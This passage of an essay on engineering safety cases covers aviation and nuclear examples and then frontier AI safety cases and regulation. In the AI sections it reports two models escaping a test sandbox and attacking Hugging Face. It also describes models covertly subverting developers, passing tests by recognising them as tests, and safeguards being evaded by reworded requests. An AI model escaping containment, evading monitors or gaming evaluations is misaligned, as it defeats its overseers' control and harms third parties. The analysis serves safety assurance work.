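Very rare faults also matter more when someone is attacking the system. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper cites data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users would almost never trigger one of these faults, but an attacker who can read the code might find one quickly.

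Layers can also lose much of their value if an attacker can see which one blocked an attempt. If two layers each independently stop 99% of random attempts, an attacker needs about 10,000 attempts on average to get past both at once. An attacker who can see which layer blocked each attempt might get past the first in about 100, keep what worked, and get past the second in about 100 more. Hiding the reason for a refusal makes this harder.

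Adaptive testing imitates an attacker who chooses each attempt based on the result of the last. If the testers get in, they have proved that a weakness exists and can be found with no more effort than they spent, but a failure shows only that people with their skill, access and time did not find a way in.

The formula for failure-free trials can still help if each trial is one team's whole campaign. Suppose 20 teams, typical of the likely attackers and working independently, each spend 100 hours without success. This supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than 14% of such teams would succeed in 100 hours. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 teams, all unsuccessful. Teams that share tools and training provide less evidence than the same number of independent teams. The result also does not cover an attacker with 1,000 hours or a technique invented later.

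Anyone who relies on adaptive tests in a safety case should specify which attackers the tests represent, give testers at least as much time and access as those attackers would have, and set a date for repeating the tests. If attackers will eventually get through, the safety case also needs evidence of how quickly someone would notice and fix the weakness they used.

### Pilots as a mitigator on the Boeing 737 MAX

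Most safety cases rely on people as mitigators, and human failure rates are among the hardest to estimate. On the 737 MAX, Boeing relied on pilots to correct a fault within seconds, but two crews could not do so.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. If the pilots reversed the movement with the switches on their control wheels and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

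On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. In both cases, a false reading from the left sensor had set off MCAS repeatedly.

Boeing had considered this hazard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and was examining how the aircraft had gained approval. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing rated unwanted MCAS action in normal flight as "major", the second lowest of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the design requirements were. It depended on four assumptions about the crew:

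- They would readily recognise the problem and counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the movement of the stabiliser. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The same sensor fault that required the pilots to respond also made it harder for them to do so. It was a shared cause, like the fire that burns through the pumps' cable.

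The NTSB compared three flights on which this happened:

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the aircraft's previous flight | Countered MCAS several times, then cut electrical power to the stabiliser trim, restored it, and cut it again when the problem returned | Landed safely |
| Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | Countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes; did not fully counter the last few movements | Crashed |
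| Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 | Cut the power with the nose still trimmed down; data suggest they later restored it, and MCAS acted again | Crashed |

None of the three crews, including the one that landed, responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to show that a prompt and correct response cannot be assumed to be nearly certain.

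Better instructions did not prevent the second crash. Nine days after the first, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered a flight manual change that described the symptoms and told crews to cut the power and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level.

The safety of MCAS depended heavily on the pilots. Suppose, for illustration, that a false reading sets off MCAS once in 100,000 flying hours. If crews fail to recover one time in ten, an aircraft is lost every million hours on average. Civil aviation commonly aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so crews would have to fail less than once in 10,000 activations. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 simulator sessions without a failure. Twenty-nine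 would be enough to support a failure rate below one in ten, but at that rate Boeing would have needed a design that depended much less on the crew.

### How piecemeal assessment hid the reliance on pilots

The FAA also set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, the space agency NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how the FAA had approved the flight controls. The JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. The documents were extensive and fragmented, which made it hard to tell whether Boeing had met the requirements.

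Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during development. The JATR describes the result as much more aggressive. Boeing decided on a revision for low speeds in March 2016, then had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and kept the rating at "major". But the JATR found that Boeing did not consistently update its hazard assessments, adequately review its assumptions, or identify the extra workload for crews.

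Meanwhile, a description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the system and could not properly judge whether pilots needed training on it. The safety assessment relied on pilots to handle a fault in MCAS, which the manual no longer described.

The approval rules contributed to this. Because the MAX was a version of an existing aircraft, Boeing had to reassess only the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected. The JATR concluded that this approach worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how people would cope with them. An integrated hazard summary would have had to cover the sensor, the software, the alerts, the manual and the training together, so a reader could have seen that the same two pilots had to deal with all of them.

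Boeing's assumptions followed FAA guidance, and the company used them for all its models. They had not obviously failed before. The JATR puts the recent worldwide record at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Pilots also deal with many problems that no designer foresaw, so taking pilots out of the safety argument would make little sense. The JATR advised removing or reducing hazards through design first and relying as little as possible on pilot action as the main mitigator.

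Where a design relies on people, the NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany the fault. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had pointed out the lack of such methods in 2002. A convincing trial would reproduce the underlying fault with all its effects and use ordinary airline crews who have no warning, because test pilots who expect the fault can show only that recovery is possible.

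### Mitigators that create new hazards

MCAS was itself a mitigator that Boeing added to improve handling at high angles of attack, but it created a new hazard by pushing the nose down when no correction was needed. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the trim as separate safety issues.

A safety case therefore has to count false actions as well as failures to act. Suppose a mitigator is needed once every ten years on average, an accident would follow each time without it, and it fails 1% of the time. It cuts the accident rate from 0.1 a year to 0.001. If it also acts once a year when it shouldn't, and 5% of those false actions cause an accident, they add 0.05 a year. The total is then 0.051, so the mitigator nearly halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold. If 10% of the false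 actions caused accidents, the system would be slightly safer without it.

Making false actions rarer often makes failures to act more common. With two sensors, a designer can let either one trigger the mitigator, which makes a missed demand unlikely but doubles the chance of a false alarm. Requiring both to agree makes false alarms unlikely, but a fault in either sensor can then block the mitigator, so its probability of failure on demand is about λT, twice that of a single sensor. On the accident flights, the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by about 20 and 59 degrees, so a requirement that they agree would have kept MCAS from acting. It would also have disabled MCAS whenever either sensor failed, which would have been acceptable if a false action was more dangerous than the handling problem MCAS was meant to correct.

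Using three sensors and acting when any two agree protects against both kinds of error. The third sensor is also more equipment to maintain, and it doesn't help if ice affects all three.

ONR expects nuclear operators to identify and protect against faults that can start inside a safety system. It treats an unwanted action by such a system as a possible start to an accident, like a burst pipe. Tests need similar care, because an automatic test can delay the system it checks, and a technician can leave test equipment connected. Each mitigator that can act when it shouldn't needs its own hazard entry in the register.

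Warnings can also do harm, even when they are all accurate. The NTSB compared the MAX crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew recognise that ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. Each alert may be a sensible mitigator for its own fault, but a crew that receives several together must work out which to deal with first. The NTSB recommended that aircraft systems tell pilots which action matters most. Any such system would need testing with several faults showing at once.

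## The argument as a whole, premise by premise, and its critics

A safety case may contain hundreds of claims, but together they make one short argument:

1. The project has identified all the serious hazards.
2. Each hazard has mitigators, and these are implemented.
3. The mitigators are effective, alone and together.
4. The total residual risk is acceptable.
5. The system is therefore safe enough for this use.

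The fifth statement follows from the first four, unless the first covers only identified hazards, as in the trap Kelly described.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, calls this kind of reasoning inductive in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), because the premises suggest the conclusion but don't guarantee it. He argues that nobody can estimate the size of the gap between them, since anyone who knew what was missing would already have added it. He would write the missing assumption into the argument as a premise. The conclusion of each step must then be true if its premises are, so all the remaining doubt concerns the evidence. The premise "There are no other serious hazards", for example, would need its own evidence, such as a record of who searched, where and by what method.

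One objection is that some unknown condition could always be missing, so the reasoning only looks airtight. Rushby accepts this as a philosophical point but thinks a definite claim draws better criticism, because whoever makes it is telling reviewers "this is where we make our stand". He also says it remains to be seen whether anyone can build a full safety case this way.

### Objections to the four premises

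Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose group developed STPA, doubts that the usual methods find the hazards. Leveson (2014), a post to a system safety mailing list, describes a new air traffic control standard that many experts on both sides of the Atlantic had produced and vetted. The analysis behind the standard assumed that accidents happen only when components fail, and her project easily found important cases it had missed. In undated lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she reports that a review of an American missile defence system found ways to launch a missile by accident, many of them with every component working as intended. The review found so many ways that testing and deployment stopped for six months.

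Leveson is promoting her own method, STPA, but the Nimrod fire was probably the kind of accident she describes. She objects to how projects search for hazards, though, and a project can use STPA for that search and cite the results in its safety case. No method can prove that the list of hazards is complete. The premise is most credible when the safety case records how people searched and which areas they did not examine.

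The objection to the second premise is that the people who write and audit safety cases may never look at the equipment. A former railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry that audits "tended to chase paper trails", as Haddon-Cave recalls. The simple remedy is to inspect the equipment, which is how inspectors found the defective fire dampers offshore. Inspection makes this premise the easiest of the four to test, although the result goes out of date as soon as someone changes the equipment.

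It is harder to show that a mitigator works, especially when it relies on software or people. In the air traffic standard, Leveson found probabilities "pulled from thin air", particularly for human behaviour. When evidence is weak, Rushby proposes changing the design until the evidence can support the claim, as Boeing could have done with MCAS. This works only if engineers write the safety case early enough to change the design.

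Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, which no test can settle. The person who accepts the risk may also not be the one exposed to it. A safety case can't solve either problem, but it can record the total risk, who bears it and who accepted it, so that others can dispute the decision.

### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave concluded from the Nimrod inquiry that military safety cases in general had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices. The documents gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked the process but not the content.

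He also objected that the documents were written to show that an aircraft was safe, rather than to examine why its hazards might make it unsafe. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to make clear that they were for managing risk, not assuming safety. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown (written by the services themselves), accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had similarly advised that a safety case should present an argument that the risks are controlled, and identify where they are not, because no system is absolutely safe.

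Haddon-Cave was wary of diagrams too. Goal Structuring Notation, which York researchers developed, uses boxes and arrows to show how claims depend on one another and on evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams several yards long and warned of a "false comfort in complexity". Kelly, who helped to develop the notation, included "the illusion of pictures" in his list of seven safety-case traps.

The Ministry of Defence still uses the term "safety case" in its 2026 policy. Calling it a "risk case" would not have saved the Nimrod, because a risk case can be just as long and just as wrong. Changing the question matters more, because a team that has to explain how its aircraft could catch fire has a reason to talk to the people who maintain it. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used.

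### The nuclear reset of 2025 and 2026

Complaints about paperwork have since led to reform in the nuclear industry. The Prime Minister commissioned a taskforce on nuclear regulation, led by John Fingleton, which reported in November 2025. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was central to the decline. The causes included costly decisions by regulators that were out of proportion to the risk, and laws that put process before outcomes. The review recommended returning the safety case to its original purpose as a document for the organisation that runs the site, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

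It also recommended that the Government, not individual regulators, set the national standard for how much risk is tolerable. This bears on the fourth premise. Elected ministers have a better claim than inspectors to make value judgements, but they also want the power stations built. A national standard would not correct a safety case that had miscalculated the total risk.

ONR responded to the review with a guide for inspectors in June 2026. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* says the guide replaces two older ones and should help sites produce practical documents that people use to run the sites safely. ONR also planned to update its main safety principles later in 2026. Fingleton expected simpler processes to improve safety.

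The demand for shorter safety cases seems to conflict with the demand for evidence about every mitigator. Lord Cullen had suggested in his Ladbroke Grove report that a safety case need not set out the assessment of each risk in detail if it describes the methods and shows where to find the details. A short report can therefore rest on a large body of evidence, as long as readers can get to it. But a site under pressure to cut pages might remove the test results and keep the assurances. ONR could check whether the reset has worked by asking control room staff to find the operating limits in the safety case and explain the reasons for them, since a page count would not show whether anyone uses the document.

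### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

Leveson writes in her slides that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", whether or not it is. People whose goal is to prove safety will show confirmation bias, focusing on evidence that supports their case and interpreting the rest to fit. She concludes that regulators should not base certification on an argument for safety.

She made the wider criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that it echoes Haddon-Cave's. In 2014 she added that the bias also affects reviewers. She prefers an approach like that of MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that requires specific tasks, including hazard analysis, and a plan for carrying them out. She does not think this approach is perfect, but she prefers it until something better exists.

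Rushby accepts that the bias is real. His main remedy is vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view, because people are better at criticising other people's arguments than their own. He worries that a safety case written for a single system may get little independent review. An industry could agree on templates that many experts had already critically reviewed, and each project would adapt one.

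Kelly had addressed the problem before Leveson's 2011 paper. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* credits him with a staged review that ends in "Argument criticism and defeat", where reviewers try to contradict the conclusion or undermine the reasoning. His 2008 warning about training concerns the same weakness.

Peter Wilkinson, who worked on the British offshore regime and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that a capable regulator provides the challenge she finds missing, and that mature regimes already follow most of her recommendations. He adds that prescriptive rules have a similar problem, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

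Peter Ladkin (2014), a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked on the mailing list why the engineers who certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from the same bias. The 737 MAX has since weakened civil aviation as an example, because its approval depended on assumptions about pilots that Boeing had not adequately reviewed. It is also evidence that the bias can occur without safety cases.

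The replies show how to limit the bias, but not that organisations usually do so. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but it signed off work it had not read. Leveson's criticism still applies where nobody outside the project has the time, skill and authority to reject a safety case.

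An experiment could help settle whether a written argument makes reviewers more or less critical. Researchers could plant errors in the evidence, give some reviewers the evidence alone and others the evidence with a safety argument, and count the errors each group finds.

### Fallacies in three real safety cases

Reviewers can also look for errors in the reasoning itself. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two of the researchers independently read three published safety cases and marked each piece of faulty reasoning. They read only the parts presented as diagrams in the two European airspace cases.

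| Safety case | Pages read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 22 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic control for the whole of European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

(Reviewer A marked a third passage in the Swiss case, but the two later agreed that its reasoning was valid.)

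One claim in the first case was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Three of its four supporting statements said only that someone had specified various parts of the training, so the argument treated a planned mitigator as if it were an effective one.

The argument in the whole-airspace case was that if each region is safe, the whole airspace is safe. It did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this error fallacious composition, and both reviewers caught it. An integrated hazard summary would have had to cover the handover.

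The reviewers often disagreed. In each of the two airspace cases, only four fallacies were on both lists. For the whole-airspace case, the method of estimating missed hazards from two teams' lists gives an estimated total of 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20 fallacies, so the reviewers may have missed about six. These numbers are too small for more than a rough guess, but they support Rushby's call for several reviewers.

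Three cases, two of them preliminary, can't show how common fallacies are in general. The reviewers were not experts in air traffic or nuclear waste, and they did not assess whether the systems were safe. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, but it gives the person who signs the safety case less reason to believe that conclusion than the document suggests.

The study also produced a checklist of 33 fallacies, including using too small a sample and ignoring counter-evidence. The checklist omits deliberate deception, on the assumption that safety arguments contain none. Such a checklist would not have revealed that BAE Systems was withholding the number of open hazards on the Nimrod.

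### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument. Rushby compares defeaters to hazards: a hazard is a way for the system to go wrong, and a defeater is a way for the argument to go wrong. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds, and later writers added a third. The invented factory press, with its light beam to protect the operator's hand, can illustrate all of them:

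- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim: the press closed on someone's glove last week.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that the claim follows: a tall operator can reach over the beam.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: the technicians ran the 200 tests on a different press.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters a regular part of writing a safety case. They call for a mostly deductive main argument, along with counterclaims, which state that a claim is false, and countercases, which argue in full that it is false. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias.

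The team then has to deal with each defeater, either by showing that the doubt is false or by changing the system or the argument to remove it. If neither is possible, the doubt becomes part of the residual risk, and whoever approves the system must accept it knowingly. For the press, the team could measure whether any operator can reach over the beam, raise the guard, or limit the claim to operators up to a certain height. Limiting the claim is acceptable only if someone keeps taller people away from the press.

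In Rushby's software example, a team claims that a program is correct because it passed its tests, and a critic suggests that it might fail only on runs longer than any test. The team could add a mathematical proof that covers runs of every length. It could also show that the program stores nothing from one cycle to the next, so a long run could not reveal a fault that short runs would miss. Either answer improves the safety case, and recording it saves later reviewers from repeating the work.

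A team using this method can't know that its list of defeaters is complete, just as it can't know that it has listed every hazard. A team that chooses its own defeaters may also pick ones that are easy to rebut, so operators, maintainers and outside critics should propose some, and past accidents can supply others. The method doesn't say how small a doubt must be before a team may set it aside. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tried Assurance 2.0 on an argument about AI and cyberattacks, concludes that practitioners must set such thresholds themselves.

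Rushby opposes making defeaters the main content of a safety case, which limits how far he would go towards a "risk case". The most useful doubts are about how the system is supposed to stay safe, and critics can't raise them until someone has explained that in detail.

Researchers are also trying to automate some of the review. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) converts safety arguments from diagrams into structured text and has language models review them against criteria based on Kelly's work. A model could check every step without fatigue, but it can't detect that a damper is disconnected if the text says it works.

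### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. They assign a probability to each piece of evidence and combine the probabilities, often using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram showing which ones depend on which others.

If a reader is 95% sure of each of the four premises, the chance that all four are true is between 80% and 95%. It is 81% if the doubts are independent, and 95% if they all have the same source. For an argument with 100 steps, each 99% certain, the chance that every step is true can be anywhere from zero to 99%, and it is 37% if the doubts are independent. The answer depends mainly on how the doubts are related, which is what people usually know least about.

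Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. Rushby (2017) recounts that they altered the inventors' own examples and showed that every method could give implausible results. Their paper, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, says that inventors usually offer one example with a plausible answer and no controlled experiment. Rushby attributes the implausible results to the methods treating a safety case as a pile of evidence and ignoring the logic that connects it.

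Counting defeaters is no better. A team that has answered nine of ten doubts scores 90%. It can raise the score to 99% by adding ninety trivial doubts and answering them all, while the one serious doubt remains unanswered.

Rushby still favours probability for weighing the evidence behind a single claim, such as a failure rate from repeated tests. But he and Bloomfield hold that no single measurement can express confidence in a whole case, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). Diemert, Shortt and Weber began the research in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) because little was known about how much engineers use these methods, and this is still unclear. A list of the most serious unanswered doubts would be more useful to the person signing than a percentage, because each doubt suggests something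 to check.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

There is no good evidence that safety cases either reduce or increase accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, even though all three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated. They found that the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and that reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes.

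Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea figures did not support her claim. Those figures began only in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so they can't show how accident rates compared before and after it.

Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group on the British regime. It found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards better, sometimes because a company had never examined its operations so systematically before. Opinions on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it can't show that safety cases reduced deaths.

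The effect of a safety rule is easier to measure when accidents are common. Rushby cites British boiler explosions, which fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895, while deaths fell from 636 to 185. But better design, operation and technology all contributed to the decline, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one rule.

Major accidents are much rarer today. Suppose an industry averaged one every ten years before it adopted safety cases. If safety cases made no difference, it would still have about a 14% chance of going the next twenty years without one. That chance would take thirty years to fall to 5%, and other things would change in the meantime. After Piper Alpha, for example, the North Sea got a new regulator as well as safety cases. Minor injuries are more frequent, but Wilkinson notes that they don't track the risk of a major accident.

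Habli and his colleagues suggest studying how safety cases change what engineers do, and comparing them with other uses of the same money. Researchers could count the hazards a team found because it had to write a safety case, the designs it changed as a result, and how often an inspection contradicted the document. They would also need to compare these projects with similar ones that spent the money on more testing or followed detailed rules. These measures could show whether writing a safety case improves the equipment or only the paperwork, but better results would not prove that safety cases prevent accidents.

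## What frontier AI developers are required and have promised to show

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to adopt safety cases while people in older industries were still arguing about the value of such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024), an early proposal, says that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and offers the safety case as one way to do it.

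Deployment can range from offering a model through an online service to publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A safety case for the online service doesn't cover publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to remove the safeguards.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthy behaviour

Developers mostly argue that a model can't cause the harm, that something would stop it, or that it wouldn't try.

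The first of these is an inability argument. If a model can't help a novice make a nerve agent, the developer doesn't need a filter for questions about nerve agents. The evidence comes from capability tests, which are only useful if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. Suppose a model fails 60 independent tasks that resemble steps in an attack. By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below about 5%. At 5%, someone who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The developer is in effect closing a hazard as "not credible", and should reopen it for each new model or better set of tools.

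In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm and relies on mitigators, such as training the model to refuse, filtering dangerous requests, limiting who has access, and running the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Of the three arguments, this is the closest to an industrial safety case. The developer must show that each safeguard is switched on wherever the model runs, and that it withstands people or models trying to get around it.

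The argument from trustworthy behaviour is the hardest to support. In November 2026 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, agreed to assess four claims of this kind at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions.
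- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last is a claim about a safeguard. It is needed because a model could pass the tests by recognising them as tests. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models do this, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

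Developers combine the arguments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure a model will act as intended. After release, it relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. A safety case for release can't reuse the one for training unchanged, because some of the mitigators are different.

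### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these companies a voluntary way to comply. CSET, a Georgetown University policy research centre, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance with the Act another way.

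Before putting a model on the market, a signatory to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says the report must cover how the company identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. The report must also justify the decision to go ahead and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to asking for the most important defeaters.

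The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires a structured search for other risks. These requirements are the closest that any of the three laws comes to requiring a complete list of hazards, although they cover only risks large enough to count as systemic.

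The report must describe every safety mitigator the company has implemented and the limitations of each. A description is weaker evidence than an inspection, but a false description would be easier to challenge than no description. Signatories must also test whether their safeguards work as planned and whether someone could get round them, for example by rewording a forbidden request. This requires evidence of effectiveness more clearly than any of SMP12's nine minimum items does.

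Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched properly and found nobody qualified. The code makes people in management responsible for the risk but doesn't require any of them to sign a statement accepting the residual risk. The company must send its report to the AI Office but doesn't have to wait for the office's approval before releasing the model.

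### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

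The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, and a company can comply fully without listing hazards outside that definition. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. It must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

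SB 53 doesn't directly require proof that mitigators are in place or work. Companies must describe how they apply mitigators and how they judge whether those mitigators are adequate. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. A company's framework must explain its internal governance but doesn't have to name anyone who accepts the risk.

The law's main strength is that it makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to testing its misuse filter every month and the company stops, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The state can also penalise materially false statements about compliance. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

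New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have required a judgement about residual risk, much like the conclusion of a safety case. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that dropped the prohibition and made the law more like SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Illinois now has a frontier safety law too.

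States can also sue AI developers under older laws. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta's claim that this was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A lawsuit can force a company to produce evidence about its safeguards, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

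### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Company safety policies are older than these laws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such a policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the policies later became a basis for legislation. One document can now serve several purposes. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the European code and secondarily on SB 53.

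Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set capability levels and the mitigators each would require. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also introduced Risk Reports, which are meant to explain how the models' capabilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in force fit together, and to assess the overall risk.

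That is close to an integrated hazard summary, and it covers the company's models together instead of one release at a time. However, the first report deliberately covered only what Anthropic called "a small number" of catastrophic risks. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July and includes rules for external review. According to Anthropic, an April change lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. This makes the reviewers more independent than a verifier that an oil company picks for itself.

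**OpenAI.** Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would therefore count as catastrophic under California law but fall below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the legal requirements and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

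The Preparedness Framework calls for a Safeguards Report on a model that reaches a high level of capability. Like the entries in a well-kept hazard register, the report should link each route to severe harm to the safeguards against it, give evidence of how well they work, and assess the residual risk. The framework is also unusually clear that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in it, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports.

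OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases by name. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Several details address faults found in the Nimrod safety case. According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines:

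- Someone else on the team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and those running the training must answer it.
- Each of the senior leaders who review the safety case can veto the run.
- A senior leader is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the safety case is valid.
- If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI has a plan ready to pause every affected run.

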